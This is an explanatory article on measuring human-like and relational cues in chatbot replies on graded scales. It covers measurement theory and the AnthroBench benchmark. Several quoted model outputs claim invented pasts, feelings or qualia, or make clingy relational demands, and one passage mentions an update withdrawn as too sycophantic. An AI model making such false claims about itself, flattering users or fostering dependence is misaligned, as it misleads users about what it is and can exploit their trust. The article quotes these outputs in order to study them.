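# Measuring human-like and relational cues in AI model outputs on graded scales

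## The cues and what measuring them involves

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, encourage this because they answer in fluent prose, usually in the first person. An anthropomorphic cue is a feature of a model's text that can lead a reader to anthropomorphize the model. Researchers have listed such cues, counted them in model outputs and, more recently, tried to rate how strong they are.

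Suppose a user tells a chatbot that parties make them anxious and asks how it copes. A reply with four common cues in it, each labelled where it occurs, might run:

> You're being really brave about this, and it's lovely that you keep trying *(warmth)*. I was the same at college and spent most parties hiding in the kitchen *(invented backstory)*. I still feel nervous when a room gets loud *(claimed feeling)*. You've got a friend in me now, so come back and tell me how it goes *(relational framing)*.

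The example is made up, but it closely resembles a real one. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's reply to nearly the same message. The reply opens with sympathy, followed by "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths" and a description of stepping outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming. The model doesn't breathe or go to parties, so it can't have had these experiences.

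### Four cues

Warmth is friendliness and care expressed in the wording of a message. ChatGPT has had a setting for it since 19 December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows job-interview advice written with the setting turned up and turned down. The warmer version opens with "You've got this", the cooler one with "Preparation should include company research". Both tell the user to practise and to have a few examples ready, so they differ almost entirely in tone.

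An invented backstory is a model's claim to a personal past, family, body or experience it does not have. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a post in which Meta's assistant mentioned having a child in a New York City school programme. Models learn to produce such sentences because people wrote most of the training text, a good deal of it about their own lives. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2022) found that in some datasets then commonly used to train dialogue systems, raters thought 20–30% of the utterances were not possible for a machine. Those datasets predate ChatGPT, and later models may behave quite differently. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that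 developers now train models away from mentions of a family or a childhood while reinforcing friendliness.

A claimed feeling is a model's statement that it has an emotion, desire or sensation, whether or not it does. Some are explicit, such as "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well", from Akbulut and colleagues' list. Others depend on how the reader interprets them. DeVrio and colleagues observe that an apology can be read as mere politeness, but a reader who thinks it sincere will take it as an expression of remorse.

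Relational framing is wording that presents the exchange as a personal relationship between model and user. It can be explicit, as in "You're my best friend", or implied by an offer or promise. For example, *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) counts "I'll hold these memories for you" as accepting a role such as therapist, friend or companion.

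### The text, the reader and the machine

Researchers measuring human-like cues have to distinguish the cue in the text from the reader's impression of a human-like system, and both from whatever is or is not going on inside the model. People often conflate the three when they talk about human-like chatbots.

The cue is in the text, so two people who disagree about whether the party reply contains a backstory can reread it and point to the mention of the kitchen.

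The impression that a system is human-like depends on the reader as well as the cue. Akbulut and colleagues describe evidence that lonely people see more humanity in vaguely human-shaped robots, and they warn that some cues prompt the impression far more readily than others. Even a denial can prompt it. Developers train systems to produce true statements such as "I'm just a language model!" to discourage anthropomorphism, but DeVrio and colleagues argue that such statements may have the opposite effect on some readers because they suggest a system capable of assessing itself.

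The researchers take different positions on models' inner states. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) state in *Mirages* that dialogue systems cannot experience empathy. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) say more cautiously in *Humanizing Machines* that pronouns, hedges and emotional words may imply mental states without the model needing to have any. Ibrahim and colleagues set the matter aside and study how users perceive systems "independent of their cognitive mechanisms". All of them could use the same score for claimed feelings, since the score records only that the statement occurs. Invented backstory is a partial exception because calling a past invented asserts something about the model, but we can establish that a language model never went to college without a theory of machine consciousness.

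These scores therefore describe only the text, but people's perceptions can be used to test them. If people who talk to a high-scoring model find it no more human-like than people who talk to a low-scoring one, the score is probably based on the wrong features. Ibrahim and colleagues ran this kind of check with 1,101 people to validate their benchmark, AnthroBench.

### Cues about the model and cues towards the user

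Researchers commonly divide cues into self-referential ones, which describe the model in human-like terms, and relational ones, which are directed at the user. Self-referential cues include invented backstory and claims of feeling. Relational cues include empathy, validation, talk of friendship and other relational framing. Warmth is also mostly relational.

Self-referential and relational cues call for different judgements. For a self-referential cue, Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether the model claims to have something, such as a personal history. For a relational cue, they ask whether it demonstrates something, such as empathy, in how it communicates with the user. A rater can identify a claim by finding the sentence that makes it. Judging empathy takes more interpretation because it depends on what the user just wrote and whether the reply suits it.

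Many sentences contain both human-like and relational cues. "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" claims a feeling and comforts the user. Ibrahim and colleagues list "relatability", the sharing of similar feelings and experiences, as a relational behaviour, yet a model can hardly share an experience with a user without claiming to have had one. Allowing only one label per sentence misses one of the cues, but scoring every cue separately counts the same words twice.

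Cues also differ in which part of the output carries them. Abercrombie and colleagues separate content (an opinion, a family, a meal the system says it ate) from register and style (pleasantries, hedging) and from voice (pitch, accent, the "um" of a hesitating speaker). They also include the roles that designers and users give a system, such as secretary or expert. Ibrahim and colleagues consider only content. This misses little about backstories and feelings, which a text asserts, but it misses more about warmth, much of which is style, such as a greeting, an exclamation mark, or "absolutely" where "yes" would do. Transcripts don't show how a voice sounds, so *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm* compares its 0-to-3 warmth score with how warm the voice sounded to two human raters, and judges role claims from the transcript alone.

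### Where the categories come from

Many of the categories now in use come from a few taxonomies published between 2023 and 2025. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote theirs as part of an argument against gratuitous human-likeness. One of their premises is that anthropomorphism "exists on a spectrum", with no threshold dividing anthropomorphic systems from the rest. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Roger Scruton, in which a portrait consists of lines and patches of paint, none of which is a face, but at some point a face appears. They also wrote that the field had no approach for quantifying linguistic factors and relating them to harms.

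Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, extended this work into a list of nineteen features, thirteen of which a system can express in words alone. The list covers relational cues more fully, including feelings towards the user, a stated relationship with the user, claims of similarity, memory of what the user said earlier, and dependence ("I feel lonely when you're not around").

Those two taxonomies drew mainly on earlier research, whereas DeVrio and colleagues studied actual outputs. They gathered 395 outputs from 50 sources (news articles, social media posts, research papers) in which somebody had described a system as human-like or an interaction as harmful, and stopped when no new kinds of expression turned up. They identified nineteen types of expression, coincidentally the same number as Akbulut and colleagues. Two of the types, expressions of vulnerability and of a right to privacy,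 had received little attention before. Because the cases had to be public, the sample leans towards notorious ones, and Microsoft's early Bing Chat appears repeatedly. The sample is therefore a good guide to the variety of expressions but can't show how common each type is.

DeVrio and colleagues also raise a difficulty for anyone who wants a scale: "All language is fundamentally human". People produced the training data and interpret the output, so a reader can reasonably anthropomorphise any system that uses natural language. Editing cannot remove every trace of human-likeness. For example, when Abercrombie and colleagues rewrite a chatbot's reply about sunshine ("As an AI language model, I don't have a physical form...") without the first person, the result is still courteous, fluent English about how people enjoy the warmth of the sun.

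A scale of human-likeness as a whole therefore has no natural zero. The problem is less severe for single cues, because a rater can say that a reply contains no invented backstory without deciding how human the rest of it sounds. DeVrio and colleagues note that people perceive some systems as human-like more often than others, so systems can still be compared without a zero point. They also worry that calling emotional language "more human" implies that people who write with less emotion are less human. A carelessly designed scale would build in that implication.

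Xiao and colleagues come closest to explicitly proposing degrees of human-likeness. They sort cues into perceptual (such as an avatar), linguistic, behavioural and cognitive, and place each kind on a continuum from low to high. Unlike Abercrombie and colleagues, they want designers to raise or lower the total intensity to suit the task, not only limit it. The framework is theoretical, and they acknowledge that they have not tested it. Its continuum also mixes the type of cue with its strength. The linguistic dimension runs from pronouns and politeness at the low end to justifying an action or managing a conversation at the high end. This ranks different cues against each other but does not help decide whether one expression of sympathy is stronger than another.

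The taxonomies remain in use. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) applies Xiao and colleagues' framework to the answers of four models, and *Not What, But How* (2026) audits responses for nine cues that closely match entries on Ibrahim and colleagues' list. But a cue can keep its name while its construct, the property that the score is meant to capture, changes. For Ibrahim and colleagues, "emotions" means that the model claims to have strong feelings. In *Not What, But How*, it means that the response "appears emotionally appealing", which describes its effect on the reader. A moving reply that claims no feelings would count under the second definition but not the first.

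### Why degrees

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a cue is present, as when a developer wants a model never to mention a childhood of its own, but other purposes require measuring how much of the cue is present.

Developers need a graded scale to notice when a model's manner changes between versions. OpenAI withdrew one update in 2025 because it was "too sycophantic" and later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it felt cold, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). A yes-or-no test for warmth could miss much of this, since a friendly chatbot and a gushing one would both pass. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured such changes across 40 personality traits, taking the largest gap between any two models in the same family for each trait. On the toolkit's own measure of trait strength, the average gap was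 0.26 for the ChatGPT models, compared with 0.13 for the Gemini models and 0.13 for the Claude models.

Measuring these cues is harder for outsiders, because providers update models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the task to checking whether a laboratory scale gives the same reading for the same object twice and reads a 100-gram weight as 100 grams. The paper studies harmful tendencies such as compliance with dangerous requests, but the same checks apply just as well to warmth.

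Researchers who study how cues affect people need graded measurements because a stronger cue does not necessarily have a stronger effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that moderately relationship-seeking models appealed to users most (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They could not have located this peak by comparing only models with and without relationship-seeking behavior.

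Policymakers also have to decide which systems their rules cover. At the end of 2025, China published draft rules for AI that interacts in human-like ways and engages users emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that how burdensome the rules became would largely depend on whether they covered companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The final measures were published on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency among the risks behind them. They apply to systems built for sustained emotional engagement and exempt task-focused tools such as customer service and workplace assistants, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*. A general-purpose assistant that helps with spreadsheets and also consoles its user falls somewhere between these categories. Because "sustained"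 is a matter of degree, regulators have to decide how much emotional engagement would bring such an assistant under the rules.

Can raters score these cues by degree, on scales that mean the same thing across models and raters? If not, a regulator's limit would be of little use. A 3 for warmth might mean gushing in one chatbot and ordinary courtesy in another, or its meaning might depend on whether a person or a language model gave the score.

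## What it means for a cue to come in degrees

A graded score must measure a specific quantity, and people use "how much" of a cue to mean at least four. Frequency is the share of messages in which the cue appears. Intensity is how strongly a message expresses the cue when it appears. People may also mean the probability that a reader sees the cue, or the size of its effect on the reader, for instance on trust or attachment.

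### Four quantities, four rankings

Suppose three chatbots each send ten messages to people who want help with a spreadsheet. Chatbot A writes "glad to help" in five of them. Chatbot B announces once, out of nowhere, that it has fallen in love with the user. Chatbot C mentions twice that it worried about the user overnight. With invented figures, a comparison of their claimed feelings might look like this:

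| Chatbot | Frequency | Intensity (1–5) | Readers who see a claimed feeling | Change in trust (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Glad to help", five times | 50% | 1 | 20% | +1 |
| B: "I've fallen in love with you", once | 10% | 5 | 70% | −6 |
| C: "I was worried about you last night", twice | 20% | 3 | 90% | +4 |

No two columns give the same ranking. Most readers hardly notice A's politeness. B makes the strongest claim, but some readers take it for a joke or a fault, and it puts people off. That reaction is plausible, given the peak that Kirk and colleagues found at moderate relationship-seeking.

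A single average can hide all of this. If we count a message without the cue as 0 and average the intensity over all ten messages, A and B both get 0.5, so five polite phrases score the same as one declaration of love. Reporting frequency and intensity separately is safer.

Probability and intensity are different but easy to confuse. The raters in *Robots-Dont-Cry* judged, from 1 to 5, whether a machine could truthfully make a given statement. Gros, Li and Yu discuss a case in which five people answer 5, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The majority verdict is "possible", and by simulating many repeats of the survey, they estimate that 84% of them would give the same verdict. The 84% measures how likely the survey is to produce that verdict, not how possible the statement is.

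Frequency and intensity are properties of the text, but detection and effect also depend on the reader, so a score for one pair may not predict the other. In a pilot study of three chatbots, *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* found that an automated human-likeness score did not align well with participants' perceptions.

### What the numbers allow

The type of scale determines what we can do with a score. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished four types by how freely we can change their numbers without losing the information they record.

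On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels. If we code invented backstory as 1 and claimed feeling as 2, we can count the cases of each and find the most common, but 2 doesn't mean more than 1. An ordinal scale also ranks the cases. Any numbers that keep the order will work, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 5, 40, and we can use medians and percentiles. An interval scale has equal gaps between consecutive values, which makes averages and differences meaningful, but its zero is set by convention. A ratio scale also has a true zero, and it is the only one of the four on which we can say that one output has twice as much of a cue as another.

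Ratios between warmth scores, like ratios between temperatures, depend on where the scale puts zero. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, a warmth score of 4 is twice a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but if we number the same steps from 0 to 4, the scores become 3 and 1, and the first is three times the second. Frequency doesn't have this problem because it comes from counting, and zero means the cue never occurred. A model that claims feelings in 40% of its messages does so twice as often as one that claims them in 20%.

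Averaging is a more common mistake than talk of "twice as warm", and it can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a rater scores warmth as 0 (none), 1 (courteous), 2 (friendly), 3 (affectionate) or 4 (adoring), and that the step from affectionate to adoring is really much bigger than the others:

| Model | Scores of four replies | Mean score | Mean if the steps really lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 |
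|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

P has the higher mean warmth on the rater's numbers, but Q has the higher mean on the true ones. The medians stay in the same order, because P's median reply is affectionate and Q's is friendly whatever numbers we give those words. If one model has at least as large a share of its replies at or above every step as the other, no renumbering that keeps the steps in order can reverse the order of the means. P and Q don't meet this condition, because all of P's replies reach "affectionate", compared with a quarter of Q's, but only Q has replies that reach "adoring".

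Stevens thought averages of ordinal scores often led to useful results and did not want to ban them, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the gaps between scale points are unequal. Some statisticians reject his scheme as a guide to practice. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that software designers had revived it without answering its early critics. But the reversal in the table follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on accepting the scheme.

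### Is each cue one continuum?

Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, calls an attribute a "heterogeneous order" when its degrees are ordered but the steps between them differ in kind. One of his examples is prison security. Prisons can be ranked from less to more secure, but one step up may come from a wall, another from a camera and another from a guard. It then makes no sense to ask whether the step from wall to camera is as big as the step from camera to guard. Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, thought the same of intelligence and called his scale a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences".

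We can apply this test to the four cues by writing out a series of steps for each and checking whether every step adds more of the same thing. In the table below, the lines with a product's name come from DeVrio and colleagues' collection, and the rest are made up.

| Step | Warmth | Invented backstory | Claimed feeling | Relational framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | "The form is due on Friday." | "Many people find a first week at work tiring." | "That's a common error." | "Here's the summary." |
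| Slight | "It's due on Friday. Good luck!" | "We all find first weeks tiring." | "Glad to help." | "Let's go through it together." |
| Moderate | "Good thinking to check! It's Friday, so there's plenty of time." | "I've had some tiring first weeks." | "I really enjoy talking about this." | "I'm here whenever you need me." |
| Strong | "You're doing brilliantly. It's Friday, and you'll manage it easily." | "My first week at the bakery wore me out." | "I was miserable when you left." | "your cyber BFF" (Pi) |
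| Extreme | "You dazzling, wonderful person! Friday! You'll be magnificent!" | "In 2009 my sister Ann carried me home from the bakery, asleep." | "in love with you" (Replika) | "You can't ignore me forever!" (Replika) |

Warmth comes closest to a single continuum. Most readers would probably put that column in the same order, and it is easy to write a new line that falls between two existing ones. But the lower steps add good wishes and the upper ones add praise of the person, so a rater who dislikes flattery might not call the last line the warmest.

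#### Backstory and what a machine could truthfully say

Claims about an invented backstory differ in how specific they are, how heavily the model hedges them and how implausible they are, even though a reply either claims a past or doesn't. These qualities don't increase together, so a claim can be high on one and low on another. For example, "I have an older sister" is vague but impossible for a chatbot, while "I suppose you could say I grew up on the internet" is so heavily hedged that it hardly claims anything.

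*Robots-Dont-Cry* comes closest to treating implausibility as a matter of degree. After discarding careless responses, Gros, Li and Yu had ratings of 880 two-turn dialogues from 286 people, with about four raters per question. The raters imagined either a futuristic humanoid robot or a smartphone chatbot from 2027. They also rated whether a human could have given the same reply, which helps separate replies that are impossible for a machine from those that would be odd from anyone. A reply about landing a substitute teaching job averaged 1.0 out of 5 for the chatbot and 5.0 for a human. An offer to marry off "one of my four attractive daughters" averaged 1.0 for the robot and 3.6 for a human. "No, I'm a dead person" averaged 1.0 for the chatbot and 1.3 for a human.

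All three replies are at the bottom of the machine scale, although one is mundane and another is absurd. The scale can therefore be used to identify a claim as false for a machine, but not to rank one false biography above another.

Possibility ratings varied somewhat by topic. When raters explained their answers, the replies they objected to for mentioning a childhood or a past averaged 1.0, those mentioning children or pets 1.2, those mentioning food 1.4, and those mentioning emotions or preferences 1.8. This order is only suggestive, because the average for emotions or preferences comes from 25 explanations and each of the others from fewer than ten.

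The middle of the scale is the least reliable part. The survey repeated one dialogue for each person, and people who had given it a 3 gave it a 3 again only about half the time. Ratings of 1 and 5 stayed the same more than 80% of the time. The researchers had already excluded the most inconsistent surveys, so the true consistency may be lower. A 3 probably often means "I'm not sure" rather than a halfway degree of possibility.

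The rating also depends on which machine the rater has in mind. The average was 3.62 for the humanoid and 3.48 for the chatbot, excluding a dataset of restaurant bookings and similar tasks, which nearly everyone found possible. This small difference makes sense because a humanoid can do some physical things that a chatbot can't. For example, Elektro, a robot that Westinghouse showed at the 1939 World's Fair, could puff on a cigarette, so it could truthfully have said that it had just smoked one.

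For backstory, it seems best to record first whether the reply claims a past and, if it does, to rate the claim's specificity and hedging separately. Possibility ratings can help decide borderline cases, such as whether "I read that book" is invented when the model's training data contained the book.

#### Strength, literalness and kinds of relationship

Claimed feelings vary in strength and also in how literally the reader should take them. "I'm dying to see how it turns out" is strong but figurative, while "Glad to help" is weak and close to a set phrase. DeVrio and colleagues' collection includes this output from Google's Gemini: "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Enjoying pizza is a mild feeling, but the claim to have it is very literal. Raters will therefore place it below "I'm dying to see how it turns out" if they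 judge strength and above it if they judge literalness, and neither placement is a misreading. Raters who are asked only "how strong is the claimed feeling?" have to choose for themselves which of the two to judge.

Relational framing is hard to grade for a different reason. It mixes at least three things: the closeness of the relationship, the role the model takes and what the model asks of the user. An offer to be someone's friend is more relational than an offer to go through a document together, but it is unclear whether an offer to be their therapist is more or less relational than an offer of friendship. The last line in the table doesn't name any relationship. It ranks high because it makes a demand on the user, and a model could make such demands while calling itself a mere assistant. Closeness may form a continuum, but roles are better treated as nominal categories.

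### From a ranking to a continuous scale

The argument for scoring a cue on a continuous scale has three premises: the cue's degrees can be ordered, the distances between them are meaningful, and one dimension is enough to represent them.

#### Order

*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) gives three formal conditions for a simple order. If text A has more of the cue than B, and B more than C, then A must have more than C. If A has more than B, B can't have more than A. Of any two different degrees, one must be greater. Relational framing may not meet the last condition, since "I'm your therapist" and "I'm your friend" may differ without either being more relational. Researchers can respond by narrowing the construct until the comparisons make sense, for instance by rating only how close a relationship the wording implies. They can then test the result by showing raters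 pairs of texts. If many raters find A warmer than B, B warmer than C and C warmer than A, their judgments don't form a simple order.

#### Distance

The harder objection is to the distances between scores. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since 1990 that practitioners of psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, assume that the attributes they study are quantities and never seriously test the assumption. He calls this pathological because, in his view, they have also stopped noticing that there is anything to test. They accepted Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by rule, under which any scoring procedure counts as measurement. Michell wrote about abilities and attitudes, but intensity ratings of text are open to the same objection. A rater who scores warmth from 1 to 5 puts the texts in order, but averaging those scores also assumes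 that adjacent scores are equally far apart.

A quantity has what Michell calls additive structure: its amounts combine, so that one amount can equal the sum of two others. Order doesn't guarantee this, but additive structure has consequences that we can check. Suppose that how likely a rater is to call a reply warm depends on the reply's warmth plus the rater's leniency. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the warmth of three replies, and *x*, *y* and *z* the leniency of three raters. Suppose the data show that

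- *a* + *y* ≥ *b* + *x*, so the second rater calls the first reply warm at least as often as the first rater does the second reply, and
- *b* + *z* ≥ *c* + *y*, so the third rater calls the second reply warm at least as often as the second rater does the third reply.

Adding the two lines and cancelling *b* and *y* gives *a* + *z* ≥ *c* + *x*. The third rater should therefore call the first reply warm at least as often as the first rater calls the third reply warm. Measurement theorists call this condition double cancellation. If the data violate it, warmth and leniency don't simply add. Michell considers such checks second best to a theory that explains what makes one level exactly double another, but he doesn't think psychology has such a theory.

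Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defended item response models, in which the probability of each answer depends on an underlying trait. (The Rasch model, a simple example, can test whether items share a common dimension.) Borsboom and Mellenbergh agreed that nobody can separately test the assumption that a trait is quantitative. But researchers do test it together with the rest of the model, and they often reject models that fit badly. Science in general works this way, they argued, because scientists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. They also pointed out that a trait could be quantitative without passing double cancellation. For example, a rater judging warmth might be lenient about exclamation marks and strict about pet names. The rater's leniency would then vary from reply to reply, and the ratings would fail double cancellation even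 if warmth were quantitative.

Michell was not persuaded. He replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. In 2008 he added that a good fit proves little when test-makers throw out the items that fit badly. He also pointed out that these models infer distances from how often people give inconsistent answers. If the inconsistency disappeared, only a ranking would be left, so better data would yield less measurement. He compared this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds that they vanish when the haze clears.

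A more recent reply, Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024), separates doubts about a measurement procedure from doubts about the attribute itself. A poor questionnaire doesn't show that happiness isn't quantitative, just as early instruments that could only rank temperatures didn't show that temperature wasn't. He also questions the inference that attributes with different causes must differ in kind. Objects can be fragile because of an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules, and a model's response could likewise be warm because of its greeting or its encouragement. He concludes that Michell hasn't given optimists about quantitative measurement a reason to give up, but that they now have to justify their optimism.

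That seems right for cues as well. Researchers can rank models by warmth without first proving that warmth is a quantity, and Michell accepts that most practical uses of test scores need only an order. But a claim that one update changed a model's warmth three times as much as another relies on the distances between scores, and needs evidence that those distances are meaningful.

#### One dimension

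Even if each cue had a good scale, one number might not cover them all. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) justify using a single number on the grounds that human-like features often occur together and are hard to disentangle. Their metric, HumT, scores overall human-like tone, but their examples show that such a scale can mix different cues. When the question is what the capital of Malawi is, the reply with low human-like tone states that it is Lilongwe. The "high" reply is "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" and the "extreme" one is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." The step from low to high adds doubt, while the step from high to extreme adds cheerfulness and the word "I". This is a heterogeneous order in Michell's sense, though it may still be useful.

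Features that occur together in current models may not do so in later ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers are making models friendlier while training them to avoid mentioning a family. If so, warmth will increase as backstory decreases, and a single score for both could stay the same.

Research on how people perceive chatbots also points to several dimensions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that people attribute moderate agency to AI systems, meaning the capacity to plan and act, but little experience, the capacity to sense and feel. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, divided perceived human-likeness into appearance, capacity and personality, and used responses from 373 participants to identify measures for each. They ran a factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and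 fall together, and it supported nine narrower measures:

| Dimension | Measures that the factor analysis supported |
|---|---|
| Appearance | a global impression; specific human-like features |
| Capacity | to feel and desire; to communicate; to choose; to think |
| Personality | competence; warmth; morality |

Claimed feelings plausibly affect whether a chatbot seems able to feel and desire, and warm wording plausibly affects how warm its personality seems, so a single total would combine cues that may act on different perceptions. The result calls for some caution because participants judged chatbots rather than isolated sentences, and Ischen and colleagues tested cues common in customer service. Factor analysis also treats the participants' answers as quantities, so it can't settle Michell's objection. Separate factors can still be correlated, so people may also form a general impression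 of human-likeness alongside the narrower ones. Ischen and colleagues recommend asking directly about human-likeness as well as using the indirect measures.

### One score or a cue profile

Instead of adding cue scores into a total, raters can keep them separate in a cue profile. Suppose they score two models from 0 to 4 on warmth, backstory, claimed feeling and relational framing, in that order. One model gets 4, 0, 1, 1 and the other gets 1, 3, 1, 1. Both total 6, but the first is effusive and the second tells users about a personal history it doesn't have, so a developer would need to fix different things in each.

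Unequal totals can mislead too, because they depend on the weights. If backstory counts double, the second model moves ahead, 9 to 6, but if warmth counts double, the first leads, 10 to 7. A model comes out ahead under all positive weights only if it scores at least as high as the other on every cue and higher on at least one. Although Borsboom and Mellenbergh disagree with Michell, they share his objection to researchers who simply add up item scores and call the sum a measurement.

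Adding up cues also assumes that each cue contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* found that nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human-like, but had a positive effect when combined with verbal cues or a human identity.

A profile often doesn't show which of two models is more human-like overall. For the effusive assistant and the one that invents memories, there may be no answer until somebody decides what the comparison is for. Someone worried about deception has reason to weight backstory most heavily, while someone worried about emotional dependence may care more about relational framing. A regulator could also avoid a total by setting a separate limit for each cue, perhaps banning invented backstory and capping how often a model calls itself the user's friend.

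## Marking cues as present or absent, and counting them

The simplest way to measure a cue is to check each message for it and report the share of messages that contain it. Ibrahim and colleagues did this on a large scale with AnthroBench, which covers fourteen behaviours in four categories:

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Personhood claims | sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
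| Internal states | desires, emotions, agency |
| Physical embodiment | having a body, moving, sensing |
| Relationship-building | empathy, validation, relatability, explicit reference to a friendship or romance with the user |

An invented backstory can fall under several of these categories. A childhood is personal history, a sister is a personal relationship, and a walk on the beach is movement. Claimed feelings fall mainly under emotions and desires, and warmth has no category of its own.

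### From 120 questions to a profile

Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 short openings, thirty for each category, that invite the model to behave in a human-like way. One is "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Gemini 1.5 Pro then adapted each opening to eight scenarios, which gave 960 prompts. The researchers chose scenarios in friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning because these call for different amounts of empathy and professionalism. In one friendship version of the childhood question, the user has just run a first 5k and remembers barely managing a lap of the playground.

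Each prompt opens a conversation with the target model. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user, with instructions to keep messages brief, sound natural and avoid flattering the chatbot. Each conversation ends after five turns, so each target model produces 4,800 messages. To check that the simulated user was believable, crowdworkers rated both sides of 290 conversations for human-likeness. The simulated user averaged 4.46 out of 5, and the target models averaged 3.47. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the target models, so much of the gap is probably due to the instructions.

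Three judge models then label the messages: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. Ibrahim and colleagues chose models from three developers in case one family had its own biases. For each behaviour, a judge receives the message, the user's message before it, a definition of the behaviour, and examples of messages that do *not* show it. In pilot tests, adding positive examples led to more false positives. The judge writes a short explanation and then answers yes or no. A text search, rather than a judge, finds first-person pronouns.

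Each judge answers three times, and its most common answer becomes its vote. The behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three judges vote yes. This takes 561,600 answers for 4,800 messages. Because there are two rounds of voting, the result can differ from a simple majority of the nine answers. If two judges each answer yes twice and the third never does, the behaviour counts as present with only four yeses. If one judge answers yes every time and the others only once each, it counts as absent with five. Such cases must be uncommon, since each judge nearly always gave the same answer all three times. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one answer per judge would be enough in future.

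The output is a cue profile that gives the percentage of messages showing each behaviour, but not the behaviour's intensity.

### What the profiles showed

The four target models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four date from 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of chatbots.

The models' profiles were similar. Relationship-building was the most frequent category, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in the friendship and life-coaching conversations.

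For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn. That is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it doesn't show that models become more human-like as they talk. If a rare cue were equally likely in every turn, about 80% of its first appearances would still come after the opening turn. A human-like behaviour in one turn also made others more likely in the next, which is better evidence that cues build on one another.

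The percentages don't measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the prompts are designed to elicit human-like replies. A model that mentions a childhood in 5% of its AnthroBench messages may never do so for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. The percentages also depend on who plays the user. Ibrahim and colleagues retested two of the models with other language models as the user, and retested GPT-4o with one user seeking emotional support and another who was sceptical. The frequencies of individual behaviours changed, but relationship-building remained more common than internal states, and internal states more common than embodiment. The ranking of categories is therefore more robust than any single percentage, and comparing two target models fairly requires the same simulated user for both.

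### The test on 1,101 people

To test whether the profiles predict what people perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,101 adults to talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, made the model high in human-like behaviour for 565 participants and low for the other 536. All participants knew they were talking to an AI system.

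Afterwards the participants rated the chatbot on four five-point scales from a standard questionnaire:

| Scale (1 to 5) | High-cue version | Low-cue version |
|---|---|---|
| Fake to natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Average of all four | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The difference in the averages was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Ibrahim and colleagues report an effect size of 0.411, measured as a rank-biserial correlation. This means that if we pick one participant at random from each group, the one from the high-cue group will have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

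Ibrahim and colleagues describe the high-cue mean as 14.9% higher, a figure they get by dividing the gap by the scale's maximum of five. Relative to the low-cue mean of 3.25, the increase is 23%. Neither percentage means much on a scale that starts at 1, so the gap of 0.75 points is clearer. The low-cue version scored above the midpoint on every scale, even though it had instructions not to use "I", express emotions or show empathy. This fits DeVrio and colleagues' argument that people can see any fluent language as human.

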